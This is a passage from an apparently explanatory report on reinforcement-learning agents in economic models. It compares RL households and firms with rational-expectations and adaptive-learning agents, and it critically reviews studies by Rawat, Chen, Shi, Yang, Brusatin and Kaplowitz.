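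The learned policies differ from the dynamic-programming policy more than one would expect from their returns. Based on Rawat's mean squared errors, consumption typically differed from the dynamic-programming solution by about 0.09 under PPO and 0.19 under DDPG, compared with a normal consumption level of 1.26.

The returns are also a poor measure of welfare. Consuming 1.26 in each of the test's 200 periods gives a total satisfaction of about 46 without discounting and about 6 with it, so the reported returns must be undiscounted. But dynamic programming maximised the discounted total. A learner that saves more than is optimal under discounting can therefore score higher than the dynamic-programming solution, and some evidently did. If all ten DDPG runs had scored 45.86 or less, the standard error around their average could not have exceeded 0.69, but Rawat reports 1.48. A measure of lost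 welfare has to use the same objective that the household is trying to maximise.

Before calling a gap bounded rationality, a modeller should run at least these checks:

- **Seeds.** Report the spread over repeated runs. If two runs out of ten produce the whole average gap, the training probably failed in those two.
- **Training budget.** See whether the gap shrinks with more training. In a model of a person, this should mean more passes over the same experiences, not a longer life. If extra passes close the gap, the algorithm had not finished learning from what the household had lived through.
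- **A second algorithm.** Give it the same experiences. A gap that both algorithms share probably comes from the experiences. In Rawat's test PPO's errors were about half the size of DDPG's, so much of DDPG's gap was its own. But PPO also trained for about 102,400 steps and DDPG for 60,000, so the two did not have equal experience.
- **The benchmark.** Dynamic programming on a grid is itself approximate. A cruder method, which replaces the model's curves with straight lines in logarithms, returned 45.88 in Rawat's test, so differences of a few hundredths mean nothing.

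Before running any simulations, it helps to separate the settings that represent the person from those that only serve the computation. The first group includes the amount of experience and the weight given to recent events. The second includes the size of the network and the number of experiences in each training batch. If the modeller attributes a gap between the learner and the rational-expectations agent to bounded rationality, that gap should change with the first group of settings and barely change with the second.

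### Agents who learn by regression

A second comparison is with an adaptive-learning agent, which also learns but has much more structure. The simplest such agent forecasts that a variable will equal its past average.

In Muth's market, where producers supply more when they expect a higher price, adjusting forecasts toward observed prices is enough to find the rational forecast. Suppose supply and demand respond equally to price. If producers expect a price 10 above the long-run mean, the actual price will be 10 below that mean on average, which pulls the forecast down. More generally, such forecasts converge if raising the forecast by one unit raises the outcome by less than one unit. Economists call this condition expectational stability, or E-stability.

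Agents of this kind forecast like a fallible econometrician and then, in many models, solve an endless planning problem without error. Evans and McGough (2015), in *Learning to Optimize*, find that combination unsatisfactory. Their agents have to learn to decide as well as to forecast. Each period, the agent acts as if there were only two dates, today and the future:

1. It uses a regression to predict what an extra unit of wealth will be worth tomorrow, which economists call its shadow price.
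2. It chooses how much to spend by weighing today's satisfaction against that price.
3. From its choice it works out what an extra unit was worth today, and adds the result to its data.
4. It re-estimates the regression, along with another that predicts how its circumstances change.

The third step resembles temporal-difference learning because the agent uses its own estimate of tomorrow's value to correct its estimate of today's value. Evans and McGough prove that, under fairly general conditions, these agents end up with the optimal policy when circumstances evolve linearly and rewards are quadratic.

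A job search makes the idea concrete. In Evans, Evans and McGough (2019), in *Learning When to Say No*, an unemployed worker receives a wage offer each period and either takes it or draws a benefit $b$ and waits. A job ends with probability $\lambda$ per period. The worker knows the benefit and the risk of losing a job, but not the spread of wages, and everything unknown enters through one number $U$, the value of having a random offer on the way. If satisfaction equals income, the worker should take a wage $w$ when

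$$\frac{w + \beta\lambda U}{1-\beta(1-\lambda)} > b + \beta U$$

The left side is the value of working until the job ends and then searching again. The right side is the value of waiting.

Suppose offers are 60 or 100 with equal chance, the benefit is 40, $\beta$ is 0.9 and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The true $U$ is about 904, and the worker should refuse anything below 81. A pessimistic worker who estimates $U$ at 600 accepts anything above 56, including the offer of 60. If this worker sees one offer of each kind, the two are worth 600 and about 810 under the current estimate, an average of 705. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises to 611. After five such rounds it reaches 647, and the worker starts to turn down 60.

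Evans and colleagues prove that $U$ converges to its true value from any starting point if the learning rate shrinks in the usual way. The worker doesn't need to explore, because it sees offers whether or not it takes them. It sees them even while employed, since each worker observes some of the offers that others receive. The agent stuck on Safe gets no such information about Risky.

Evans and colleagues then simulated 6,000 learners, with a constant learning rate, against 6,000 rational workers. When benefits rise, unemployment among the rational workers jumps because many quit jobs that are no longer worth keeping. Learners know the new benefit but adjust $U$ only gradually, so the jump is much smaller. When wages fall, learners do worse. They keep refusing offers that they will later accept, and their unemployment overshoots its new level. Both groups end up with similar unemployment,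 but the timing differs in ways that could be tested. Evans and colleagues do not test these differences on data.

### An economy with two steady states

In the monetary economy of Chen and colleagues, learners and rational-expectations agents can end up with different long-run outcomes. One household decides each quarter how much to spend, how long to work and how many government bonds to hold. The central bank aims for inflation of 4 per cent a year and, near that target, raises the interest rate by more than one point for each extra point of inflation. Because the rate cannot go below zero, it must respond less to inflation as inflation falls. In the long run, the interest rate must also equal inflation plus a real return of about 4 per cent. The bank's rule meets this condition at two inflation rates, 4 per cent and 0.56 per cent, so the economy has two steady states. Rational expectations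 is consistent with either one and does not determine which will occur.

Regression learners can settle at only one of the model's two steady states, and tax policy determines which. When taxes rise enough with government debt to keep the government solvent, they can learn the steady state with 4 per cent inflation. If they expect inflation one point above it, actual inflation is about 0.77 points above it, and forecasts drift back. Around the lower steady state, the same error produces inflation about 1.34 points above it, and forecasts drift away. When taxes do not rise enough, the result reverses, and only the lower steady state is learnable.

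The deep learner reached all four steady states. It has information only about its own satisfaction and, like Shi's learner, has an actor and a critic. Chen and colleagues explain that it adjusts its behaviour to increase its long-run satisfaction, whereas the stability conditions for regression learners come from a linear approximation near each steady state. They conclude that an economy could end up in more states than economists had thought.

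Several features of the experiment weaken that conclusion. The household stops learning once its choices come within 0.01 per cent of the steady state, and keeps those choices for ever. Without this rule, it came very close to the 4 per cent steady state after about 750,000 quarters, then drifted away and moved around it in long cycles. Chen and colleagues wrote in a 2023 version of the paper that the household could solve the model in every policy regime. In the 2025 version, they added that learning is slow and may be unstable without early stopping.

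Chen and colleagues gave the household a good deal of help in finding the rational solution. In the main experiments, it could choose only within about 1 per cent of the steady state, which lay at the middle of each range, so a household that always picked the middle would have been right from the first quarter. They also lowered the learning rate tenfold at a time, from a default of 0.0003 to 0.00000003, until the household converged. Convergence is not evidence that learners find the rational solution if the modeller chose the learning rate because it led there.

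In a harder test, the household could explore a range containing both steady states. It took between 5 and 10 million quarters to settle at 4 per cent inflation, although the lower steady state gives more satisfaction. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that active monetary policy stabilises the economy. However, this test also used the stopping rule, and a household that stops at the first steady state it comes near cannot compare the two.

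The learner may also drift from the steady state because it can influence inflation. A rational household in this model takes prices as given, but the learner is the only household in the economy, so its spending sets the price level. Its best policy may therefore differ from the rational-expectations one, in which case leaving the steady state would be a sensible response to the problem it faces. Training many small households together would remove each one's influence over prices.

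The experiment shows that a stability condition derived for one kind of learner need not hold for another. The table compares the agents discussed so far.

| Agent | What it knows | What it estimates | Does it optimise? | Where it ends up | What the modeller must choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational expectations | Its tastes and the true probabilities, including how prices form | Nothing | Yes | In a rational-expectations equilibrium from the start | Which equilibrium, if there are several |
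| Adaptive learning | Its tastes and which variables to use in forecasts | The coefficients of its forecasts | Usually, given its forecasts | In a rational-expectations equilibrium if that is stable and the regression has the right form | The regression, the learning rate |
| Evans and McGough's optimisers | Its tastes and the form of its regressions | How circumstances change, and the value of extra wealth | Over two dates at first, and fully once it has learned | At the optimal policy in linear-quadratic problems | The regressions, the learning rates |
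| Reinforcement learning | The rewards it receives, and sometimes its tastes and budget | Action values, and often a policy | It aims for what looks best, apart from exploration | At the optimum, at a false belief or nowhere, depending on exploration and the network | Starting values, learning rate, exploration, memory, network, length of training |

### Resting points with false beliefs

A learner that has stopped changing may still be wrong. Economists have defined several kinds of equilibrium that require less of people than rational expectations does, and these help describe what such a learner has achieved.

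Temporary equilibrium, an idea that John Hicks emphasised in the 1940s, is the least restrictive equilibrium concept here. It requires only that markets clear today, given whatever people expect. In Muth's market, any expected price leads to some price at which supply equals demand. Learners who trade in a market that clears are in temporary equilibrium at every date, even if they are still learning.

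Internal rationality depends only on the agent's own beliefs and choices. As Evans and McGough describe it, Klaus Adam and Albert Marcet (2011) modelled investors who hold a complete and consistent set of probabilities for future share prices and act optimally on them. Rational expectations also requires investors to know the exact formula by which the market turns shocks into prices. The household that believes its risk of job loss is 2 per cent is internally rational. So is a learner that has replayed a fixed record until its values settled, at least if it has a separate value for every state and action. A learner still in training usually is not.

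In a self-confirming equilibrium, like that of the agent that always plays Safe, beliefs may be false only about what people's own behaviour keeps them from observing. Fershtman and Pakes (2011), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, define a similar concept directly in terms of values. They study competing firms that cannot see each other's costs, such as electricity generators deciding when to do maintenance. An experience-based equilibrium consists of a set of states, a strategy for each firm and a value for each possible action, and it meets three conditions:

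1. Play never leaves the set of states, and keeps returning to every state in it.
2. Each firm chooses the action with the highest value.
3. Within the set, the values of the chosen actions equal the average discounted profits that those actions really bring.

This concept describes a settled Q-learner better than any of the others, and Fershtman and Pakes compute their equilibria with a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The agent stuck on Safe meets all three conditions. It visits only Good, values Safe correctly at 10, and prefers it to Risky, which it values at 9.85. Trying Risky once would actually be worth 10.17, but the third condition does not cover actions that the agent never takes. As a result, there can be many equilibria, and the modeller has to find out which one the firms are in.

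In a restricted-perceptions equilibrium, people take only some of the relevant information into account. Suppose bad weather in Muth's market tends to last two seasons, but producers look only at the average past price. Their forecast is right on average, and no other fixed number would do better, but anyone who remembered last season's weather could forecast better. A learner whose state leaves out something useful can at best reach an equilibrium of this kind. If it uses a neural network, it may not reach even that, because training may not find the best policy the network can represent.

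Berk–Nash equilibrium covers people who consider only a certain family of explanations, none of which may be true. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, introduced it for games, with self-confirming equilibrium as a special case in which the family includes the truth. Esponda and Pouzo (2015), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, extended it to a single agent planning over time. The agent acts optimally on its belief, and the belief puts all its weight on the explanations $\theta$ that minimise

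$$\sum_{s,a} m(s,a)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\log\frac{P(s'\mid s,a)}{P_\theta(s'\mid s,a)}$$

where $m(s,a)$ is the share of time that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The inner sum measures how badly an explanation predicts what follows.

The agent in the earlier example thinks the chance of falling after Risky must be 0.35 or 0.7, when it is really 0.2. The inner sum is 0.054 for 0.35 and 0.534 for 0.7, so the agent leans towards 0.35 while it keeps trying Risky. Once that belief has led it to play Safe all the time, $m$ is zero for Risky, so both values fit perfectly.

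False beliefs can also persist despite a steady flow of evidence. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker does not realise that firms fire more people when jobs are hard to find. The worker is therefore unemployed mostly in bad times, concludes that jobs are always hard to find, and accepts wages that are too low. In another, a saver invests most when productivity happens to be low, so he underestimates productivity and keeps investing too little.

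Esponda and Pouzo proved that a Berk-Nash equilibrium exists when there are finitely many states and actions. In *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2022), Anderson, Duanmu and colleagues extended the proof to continuous quantities such as savings. The concept suits a model-based learner that fits a limited family of transition probabilities to its records. A model-free learner has no such family, so the definition applies to it only by analogy.

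A learner that keeps a constant learning rate or never stops exploring exactly satisfies only one of these definitions, temporary equilibrium. At best, it stays near one of the others.

### The case for rational expectations

Most economists know that people do not literally have rational expectations, but they defend the assumption on other grounds. Each of these defences looks different when we compare the rational-expectations agent with a learner.

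The first defence is that persistent mistakes are costly, so people find and remove them. Lucas and Prescott made this objection to fixed forecasting rules. But the household that underestimates its risk of job loss fivefold loses only 0.13 per cent of its consumption, or about 40 a year on an income of 30,000, which is too little to justify much research. If losing the job cut its income to 10 instead of 40, the same false belief would cost about 1 per cent. The defence is therefore stronger for large and frequent decisions than for a household's precautionary savings. It is weakest for mistakes about untried options, because people never see the losses these mistakes cause.

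Economists also value rational expectations because one assumption replaces many free parameters. Reinforcement learning compares badly here, since Chen and colleagues list 28 settings for their learner in the main experiments, from the learning rate to the limits on what it may choose. Moll adds that the founders of rational expectations valued it for making models "operational", meaning economists could compute them and fit them to data.

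However, assuming rational expectations doesn't always determine what happens, as the two steady states show. It can also push free parameters into other parts of a model. Molavi (2019), in *Macroeconomics with Learning and Misspecification*, notes that standard models need added frictions, such as consumption habits and costs of changing investment, to match the way economies respond to shocks. Molavi removes several of these and instead assumes that people summarise the economy with a small number of hidden factors, which adds one parameter, the number of factors. With a single factor, output and investment rise gradually after a shock and then fall back, as they do in the data. The rational version of the same model lacks this pattern. Molavi set the parameters to standard values rather than estimating them, so this is more a promising demonstration than a fair comparison. Moll's point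 about computation now counts against rational expectations, because the assumption makes models with many different households harder to solve.

The remaining defence of rational expectations is that people who learn will reach them anyway, so modellers may as well start there. The theorems on job search and on learning to optimise support this defence, but they rely on a stable environment and on agents who receive the right kind of evidence. In Esponda and Pouzo's example, evidence can mislead a worker for ever. Learners may also settle on a bad rule. Evans and McGough cite an example by Martin Lettau and Harald Uhlig in which a consumer scores each rule of thumb and follows the one with the highest score. The consumer can end up spending everything in good times, apparently because the good times raise the score of a rule that applies only then. Even when learning converges, it may take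 longer than a working life. Convergence is therefore a decent reason to assume rational expectations about things people meet every week, but a poor reason to assume them about a first spell of unemployment.

All three defences reflect a worry that people's expectations can be wrong in endless ways once a modeller gives up rational expectations. Sargent called this a "wilderness", in which the modeller can explain anything by picking a suitable mistake. Molavi responds by letting the modeller choose only the limits on what people can consider. Within those limits, people adopt the beliefs that best fit what they observe, so their beliefs follow from the model and change when policy does. Evans and McGough (2020), in *Agent-level Adaptive Learning*, propose a different restraint, that people in a model should be about as sophisticated as the economist who builds it. Moll's three criteria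 narrow the modeller's choice further.

These replies work well for beliefs that have settled. They work much less well for a household that has been learning for fifty quarters, because its behaviour still depends on its starting values, learning rate and exploration, which no equilibrium concept determines. A modeller who wants to study people while they are still learning has to base these settings on evidence, and should test the result against different evidence.

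## Modelling a change of policy and prices set by learners

Economists often build a model to predict what a new policy would do, so the model has to describe behaviour correctly under the new policy as well as the old one. In 1976 Robert Lucas pointed out that people adapt their behaviour to the policy they live under. A relationship estimated from past data may therefore stop holding as soon as a government bases a new policy on it. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

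The household that earns 100 and has a 10 per cent risk of earning only 40 next year does best to save 6.1. An economist who had watched many such households might conclude that people save about 6 per cent of their income. If the government then raises the income of the unemployed from 40 to 70, a household that knows its risk cuts its saving to about 2.0, because it would lose less income if it lost the job. A forecast based on the old figure would be about three times the actual saving. To avoid this mistake, a modeller has to decide what the policy leaves unchanged, such as tastes and the risk of job loss, and work out the new saving from that.

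### Learned values under a new policy

The critique applies only partly to a reinforcement learner, because the modeller fixes the learning rule, not the behaviour, and the learner's values come from rewards that depend on policy. If a change of policy lasts, the learner's saving should change too. But a model-free learner responds only to what it has experienced.

Such a household goes on saving 6.1 until it loses its job and finds that unemployment is less bad than before. If the risk of losing a job is 10 per cent a year, 35 per cent of households will still not have lost one after ten years. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a separate value for each situation, the value of being unemployed takes about seven spells of unemployment to move halfway to its new level, or about seventy years at one spell a decade. Announcing the policy helps only a household that has a partial model to plan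 with, and the same is true of the news that the factory will close.

Some learners never respond to a change of policy. In the Good and Bad example, suppose a new policy removes the danger from Risky, so that it gives a reward of 1.5 forever and is worth 15. An agent that always plays Safe and never explores will keep playing Safe, which is worth 10.

The learning rule may itself change with policy. Someone who barely notices prices when inflation is 2 per cent a year may check them daily when it is 50 per cent. A modeller who estimates a learning rate in calm years and applies it to a crisis makes the mistake that Lucas described, but with the learning rule instead of the decision rule. Ilut and Valchev's agent avoids some of this problem because its learning rate depends on how uncertain it is.

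### Shi's monetary experiment

In the 2025 paper, Shi tests a learner on an unannounced change in monetary policy. A single household receives an income of about 1 unit of goods a day and decides how much of it to store and how much money to hold. Money gives no satisfaction, but it makes shopping cheaper. Each unit of consumption costs an extra $v/\kappa$, where $v$ is consumption divided by the purchasing power of the money held, and $\kappa$ is 1,000.

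The learner has an actor and a critic, like the one in Shi's growth economy. It lives for about 27 years with a constant money supply. The supply then starts to grow by 1 per cent a day, enough to multiply prices by 38 in a year, and the learner lives for about 60 more years. Shi repeats the simulation 50 times at each of two levels of exploration and reports the medians.

The rational household holds money up to the point where one more unit would save as much in shopping costs as it would lose in value:

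$$\frac{v^2}{\kappa} = 1-\frac{\beta}{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is one plus daily inflation, and $\beta$ is 0.99999. When inflation rises from zero to 1 per cent, $v$ rises from 0.1 to 3.15, and the household cuts its holdings from 13.256 to 0.420. This is a fall of 97 per cent, although Shi describes it in the text as around 90 per cent.

| Agent | Change in money holdings | Goods stored, before and after | Daily inflation after the change |
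|---|---|---|---|
| Low exploration | −22% | 0.25, then about 0.22 | about 1.5% |
| High exploration | −25% | 0.23, then 0.23 | about 1% |
| Rational expectations | −97% | 0.217, then 0.217 | 1% |

Shi concludes that the learners adapt to the new regime, because their choices move towards the rational ones without reaching them, and that a rational-expectations agent lacks this ability. Details in the paper give several reasons to doubt these conclusions.

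Shi plotted these paths from a test phase, with learning and exploration switched off, using learners that had already spent 60 years under the new policy. When money growth jumps in the plots, the networks stay the same and only their inputs change, one of which is the previous day's inflation. The plots therefore show how an experienced household would react to a return of inflation, but not how long a household takes to learn about inflation in the first place, which is what a policymaker would want to know.

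The inflation figures also need explaining. In this economy,

$$\pi_t = 1.01 \times \frac{m_t}{m_{t+1}}$$

where $m$ is the purchasing power of the household's money. If holdings are stable, inflation must be 1 per cent. Steady inflation of 1.5 per cent would shrink holdings by about 14 per cent a month, and almost nothing would be left after a few years, yet Shi reports a fall of only 22 per cent. One possible explanation is that the low-exploration learner's holdings jump about from day to day. If they alternate between 10 and 11, inflation alternates between 11.1 and −8.2 per cent. The average of the daily rates is then 1.46 per cent, although prices rise by only 1 per cent a day over any longer period. In that case, the learner would have caused more erratic prices and not faster inflation.

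The experiment doesn't test whether the rational agent can adapt. Shi solves for its behaviour separately in each regime and joins the two paths, so the agent switches completely on the day of the change. To model a rational agent that a policy change could surprise, a modeller could make the regime part of the state, with a probability of switching that the agent knows.

The comparison has a deeper problem, which is that the two agents face different incentives. At 1 per cent inflation, holding 13.256 in money would cost the rational household about 0.13 a day, a tenth of what it consumes. The learner, like Chen and colleagues' household, is alone in its economy and sets the price level itself, and the government hands all new money to it. After substituting this transfer into the household's budget, Shi obtains

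$$c_t\Big(1+\frac{v_t}{\kappa}\Big)+s_{t+1} = y_t+s_t^{\alpha}$$

where $c$ is consumption, $s$ is stored goods and $y$ is income (government spending is zero). Inflation does not appear. Whatever the learner loses on its old money, it gets back as new money, so holding more costs it nothing and always makes shopping cheaper. Its best policy is to hold as much money as it can in both regimes. Shi explains the learners' smaller holdings by saying that inflation leaves them with fewer real resources, but this equation rules that out. The gap between 25 and 97 per cent therefore does not measure how irrational the learners are, and it is unclear why they cut their holdings at all.

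Finally, the learners had trouble detecting policy changes that barely affected their rewards, which is why Shi made this one so drastic. Even this change lowers the rational household's consumption by only 0.3 per cent, while its daily income varies with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. Real people may well ignore a small rise in inflation too. But a central bank that raises its inflation target from 2 to 3 per cent a year needs to know who will notice, and in this model that depends on technical settings that nobody has matched to data.

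### Why prices are hard to forecast

Under rational expectations, a household that wants to forecast interest rates must forecast the whole distribution of wealth. A small example shows why.

Suppose the interest rate in an economy depends only on total wealth, and a household with 10 spends 6, one with 50 spends 10, and one with 90 spends 12. Two households with 50 each carry 80 into next year. If one has 10 and the other 90, they carry 82. Total wealth and the interest rate are the same in both cases this year but will differ next year. This year's interest rate is therefore not enough to forecast next year's, so prices do not have the Markov property that a Bellman equation needs.

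The rational household's Bellman equation therefore includes the distribution:

$$V(s,g,z) = \max_{c}\; u(c) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s',g',z') \mid s,g,z\big]$$

Here $s$ is the household's own income and wealth, $z$ is a shock that affects everyone, such as a change in productivity, and $g$ lists the share of households at each combination of income and wealth. In Moll's illustration, $g$ has 100,000 entries. To forecast $g'$, the household must also know how everyone else will save. Mathematicians call this equation the master equation and nickname it the "Monster equation".

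Per Krusell and Anthony Smith introduced a well-known shortcut in 1998 that makes the model much easier to solve. Households forecast a summary of the distribution, such as average wealth, and infer prices from that. Moll finds this nearly as implausible as the full calculation, and knows of no evidence that people forecast average wealth to predict interest rates.

### Moll's three criteria

Moll's alternative is for households to forecast prices directly, and the three criteria are meant to limit how a modeller may describe those forecasts.

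**The model should be easier to compute.** Several popular models of biased beliefs fail this test because they distort the rational forecast, for example by exaggerating recent news, so the modeller still has to compute it. A reinforcement learner is a good candidate because it needs only the prices and rewards it observes. But starting households at the rational solution, as Kaplowitz does, would require solving the master equation in an economy where prices depend on everyone's wealth. Learning can also be slow enough to cancel the saving in computation, as it was for Chen and colleagues' household.

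**Beliefs should fit the evidence.** Surveys find that people disagree widely about the future, whereas under rational expectations everyone with the same information agrees. An advantage of modelling people as learners is that those with different pasts will disagree without any further assumption. However, Moll suspects that standard reinforcement learning would end up close to rational expectations and would need changes to match what people believe. As with the risk of job loss, a model-free learner also has no explicit forecast to compare with survey answers.

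**Beliefs should respond to the model economy.** Moll divides this criterion in two. In a familiar and stable environment, beliefs about prices should be roughly right, and Moll suggests judging errors by how much they reduce welfare. Lucas raised this concern earlier, in a lecture that Moll quotes, complaining that prices in the models of the 1960s "bore no relation to" the expectations those models assumed. Settled learners do fairly well here, because a mistake that often hurts them a lot will show up in their rewards, but they do badly on actions they have stopped trying.

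The other half requires beliefs to respond to policy in every environment, including unfamiliar ones, where they may be further from the truth. Researchers therefore can't just insert today's survey answers into a model, since the answers would change with the policy. They can ask people what they would expect under a hypothetical policy, but they would need a new survey for each one. A model-free learner meets this requirement only after its rewards have changed, which is a serious weakness for policies that are announced in advance or matter mainly in rare events.

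### Structural reinforcement learning

Moll and three co-authors have since built a method along these lines in *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Each household knows its tastes, its budget and the probabilities governing its own income. It doesn't know how interest rates, wages or economy-wide shocks evolve, and learns about them from simulated histories.

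Their main example is an economy in which households with risky incomes lend to and borrow from each other. For every loan there must be a borrower, so the interest rate has to make total net saving zero. Each household's spending depends on its own wealth and income, the economy-wide shock and the current interest rate, but not on the distribution of wealth. The computer finds this rule as follows:

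1. It starts with a guess at how much a household spends in each situation.
2. It simulates 512 histories of the economy, each about 170 years long. The rule gives each household's saving at any interest rate, so adding up across households gives total saving at each rate. The computer picks the rate at which the total is zero.
3. It calculates the average discounted satisfaction that the rule brings across these histories.
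4. It adjusts the rule slightly in the direction that raises this average, treating the simulated interest rates as fixed.
5. It repeats the process with new histories until the rule stops changing.

For the third step, the estimated value of the rule is

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\beta^t A^n_{0\to t}\,u\big(c(z^n_t,p^n_t)\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of histories, $T$ is their length and $p$ is the interest rate. The matrix $A^n_{0\to t}$ contains the probabilities of moving from each combination of income and wealth to every other by date $t$. Because the household knows these probabilities, the method calculates them exactly and uses simulation only for prices and economy-wide shocks. Nobody has to write down how households think interest rates evolve. Treating interest rates as fixed in the fourth step keeps a household from acting as if it could move the market,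 which avoids the problem with Shi's lone learner.

On a single graphics processor, the method solves the lending economy in about 75 seconds, Krusell and Smith's model in 57 seconds, and a model with sticky prices, in which firms learn from the same histories as households, in three minutes and 20 seconds. The lending economy's time is the most impressive because the organisers of a project published in 2010 asked several teams to solve both that economy and the Krusell–Smith model, and dropped the lending economy after no team solved it.

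Yang and colleagues check accuracy in three ways. When interest rates follow a simple known process, the learned rule is almost identical to the one from dynamic programming. In the Krusell–Smith model, total consumption and capital follow nearly the same paths as in a rational-expectations solution that keeps the whole distribution in the state. In the lending economy, letting households remember last year's interest rate as well as this year's hardly changes what they do.

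The Krusell–Smith comparison is a weaker test than it looks. In that model, total capital can be calculated from the interest rate and productivity, and it is nearly enough to predict next period's total, so a household that sees current prices misses very little. The test with last year's interest rate is more informative about the lending economy, but it adds only one year of memory. Neither test covers an economy prone to financial crises, where Yang and colleagues most hope to apply the method and where the distribution of wealth may matter more.

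These households are boundedly rational only in what they pay attention to. They look at current prices and ignore everything else that might help to forecast them, so they settle in a restricted-perceptions equilibrium. Within that limit, they optimise almost perfectly. They also have plenty of experience, because the computer revises the rule about 480 times and simulates some 42 million years of history in the process, so no household is pessimistic just because it was unlucky. Yang and colleagues say they do not regard the method as a realistic model of human learning, and Rawat groups it with methods for solving models.

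They say the method meets Moll's first and third criteria but not the second. The claim about the third is fair for a policy that has long been in place, since the modeller can retrain households under it and obtain new behaviour. It is less convincing for the first few years after a change, because a retrained household behaves from the first day as if it had long experience of the new policy. The method therefore skips the period in which people are still learning about the policy.

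In one accuracy test, Yang and colleagues used only 24 histories in the Krusell–Smith economy, and separate runs produced noticeably different spending rules for rich households, whose situations rarely come up. These differences resemble disagreement among people who have each seen only a little. But all households within a run share the same rule, so the rules differ only between runs. To turn the method into a theory of beliefs, Yang and colleagues suggest that households should learn throughout their lives, give more weight to some experiences than others, and perhaps learn an explicit model of prices.

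### When everyone is learning

A modeller can also simulate the learners individually. In *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga (2025) put 20 learning households into the Krusell–Smith economy. The households learned to spend a large share of their wealth when poor and a small, nearly constant share when rich, as in the original model. Total capital became almost perfectly predictable from its previous level, although nobody had built that relationship into the model. In a version with unequal returns, households whose savings earned nothing learned to spend nearly everything they had. A related economy with 529 households took about two hours to train on an ordinary processor.

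The 20 households share one neural network, so each learns from what happens to all the others. This speeds up training, and Gabriele and colleagues compare it to social learning. Like other ways of pooling experience, it also prevents differences in the households' pasts from making them behave differently.

Learners who do not share their values create another difficulty. The transition probabilities that one learner faces include the behaviour of the rest:

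$$P_i(s'\mid s,a) = \sum_{b}\pi_{-i}(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

where $b$ stands for what the others do and $\pi_{-i}$ for their policies. As the others learn, $\pi_{-i}$ changes, and so does $P_i$. Each learner is in effect living through a continual change of policy, and the theorem that Q-learning converges no longer applies. Gabriele and colleagues describe convergence in such economies as an open problem.

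How a learner weights past experience then strongly affects how quickly it adapts. Suppose a firm can earn 5 a period by charging the market price or 10 by undercutting it. After the firm has undercut for 100 periods, its rivals learn to do the same, and undercutting then earns only 4. If firms count only the current period's profit, one that weights all its experience equally needs more than 500 further periods to value undercutting below 5, while one with a constant learning rate of 0.1 needs 18.

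Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling*, model an economy with 100 firms that make consumer goods. Most follow a simple rule, adjusting their price towards the market average or their output towards demand. Between 1 and 20 firms instead use Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1. A learning firm sees only how its price compares with the average and how its output compares with demand, then chooses how much to change its price and output. Brusatin and colleagues call the learners "fully rational" because they maximise profit, and the other firms boundedly rational. In this report's sense, the learners are boundedly rational too, since they know neither the transition probabilities nor what their rivals are doing.

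The strategy a single learner finds depends on how many firms each customer visits. When customers visit two, the learner produces little and charges very high prices. When they visit five, it prices slightly below its rivals and sells a great deal. When two learners share one table of values, undercutting is still profitable. With three or more, it no longer is, and the learners charge roughly the market price for a much lower profit. The customers and the rule-following firms follow the same rules as before, so only the extra learners can have changed which strategy is best.

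Firms with separate tables earn higher average profits than firms that share one, although they cannot communicate. Three firms can all keep undercutting, but with four or more they begin to split into groups, some undercutting and others charging the market price. With 15, a few charge high prices to a small number of customers. The averages come from 20 test simulations of each trained economy, so they do not show whether the same groups would form if the firms learned again from the beginning.

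## Testing the model on households and investors

The learning households and firms described so far exist only in simulations. To show that real people behave like them, a researcher needs to find a pattern in the data that the learning model predicts but rival explanations do not.

If a household knows the true probabilities, how much it should spend depends only on its savings, its job, its tastes and the chances of what comes next. Two such households with the same savings, job and tastes should therefore spend the same today, even if one has been unemployed four times and the other never. If they don't, something is wrong with the standard model, but learned values are only one possible explanation. Past unemployment would also affect the spending of a household that revises its estimate of the risk and then plans perfectly. Differences in patience could also link work history to spending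 without any learning, because an impatient household may have both no savings and a patchy work record.

| Explanation | Spending after frequent unemployment, given today's savings and job | Share spent of an extra payment |
|---|---|---|
| Known probabilities, same tastes | No different | Large only if savings are low today |
| Updated probabilities, exact planning | Lower | Smaller, in Kaplowitz's calculations |
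| Lasting impatience | Higher, if the impatient lose jobs more often | Larger for impatient households |
| Learned values | Lower | Larger, in Kaplowitz's simulations |

### Kaplowitz's two targets

From late March to the end of July 2020, the US government added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Some workers who lost their jobs in March received the money in April, but similar workers waited until June because of processing delays. In *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits*, Ganong, Greig and colleagues (2024) used bank records to study how people spent the money. Their preferred estimates of the marginal propensity to consume (MPC), the share of the payment that a household spent, were 0.53 for households that had held little money in 2018 and 0.29 for the others. Kaplowitz takes these estimates as a target.

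Economists usually explain a high MPC with a borrowing limit, since someone who has no savings and can't borrow can't spend money until it arrives. That explanation fits poorly here because the benefits were generous enough to move the median unemployed household from the 38th to the 63rd percentile of bank balances.

The second target comes from *Scarred Consumption* (2024). Malmendier and Shen gave each household an index of past unemployment that runs from 0 to 1 and weights recent spells more heavily. Households with a higher index spent less, even after controls for current income, wealth and employment.

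Kaplowitz's simulated household receives 1 unit of income per quarter (equivalent to $9,042) when employed and 0.47 when unemployed. Each quarter, it has a 6.1 per cent chance of losing its job if employed and a 39 per cent chance of finding one if unemployed. It cannot borrow, and it starts from the rational values and updates its network once a quarter for 50 quarters.

To measure the marginal propensity to consume, Kaplowitz freezes learning and compares what each unemployed household would spend with and without a payment of 0.784, equivalent to $7,200. Eight quarters into the simulation, households that started with below-median savings spend 50% of the payment and the others spend 34%. Past unemployment lowers spending in the simulation, as it does in Malmendier and Shen's data, but the coefficient is −0.038, compared with −0.280 in the data. These coefficients are not strictly comparable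 because the simulation is quarterly and the survey data come every two years.

### From a lost job to a steeper spending rule

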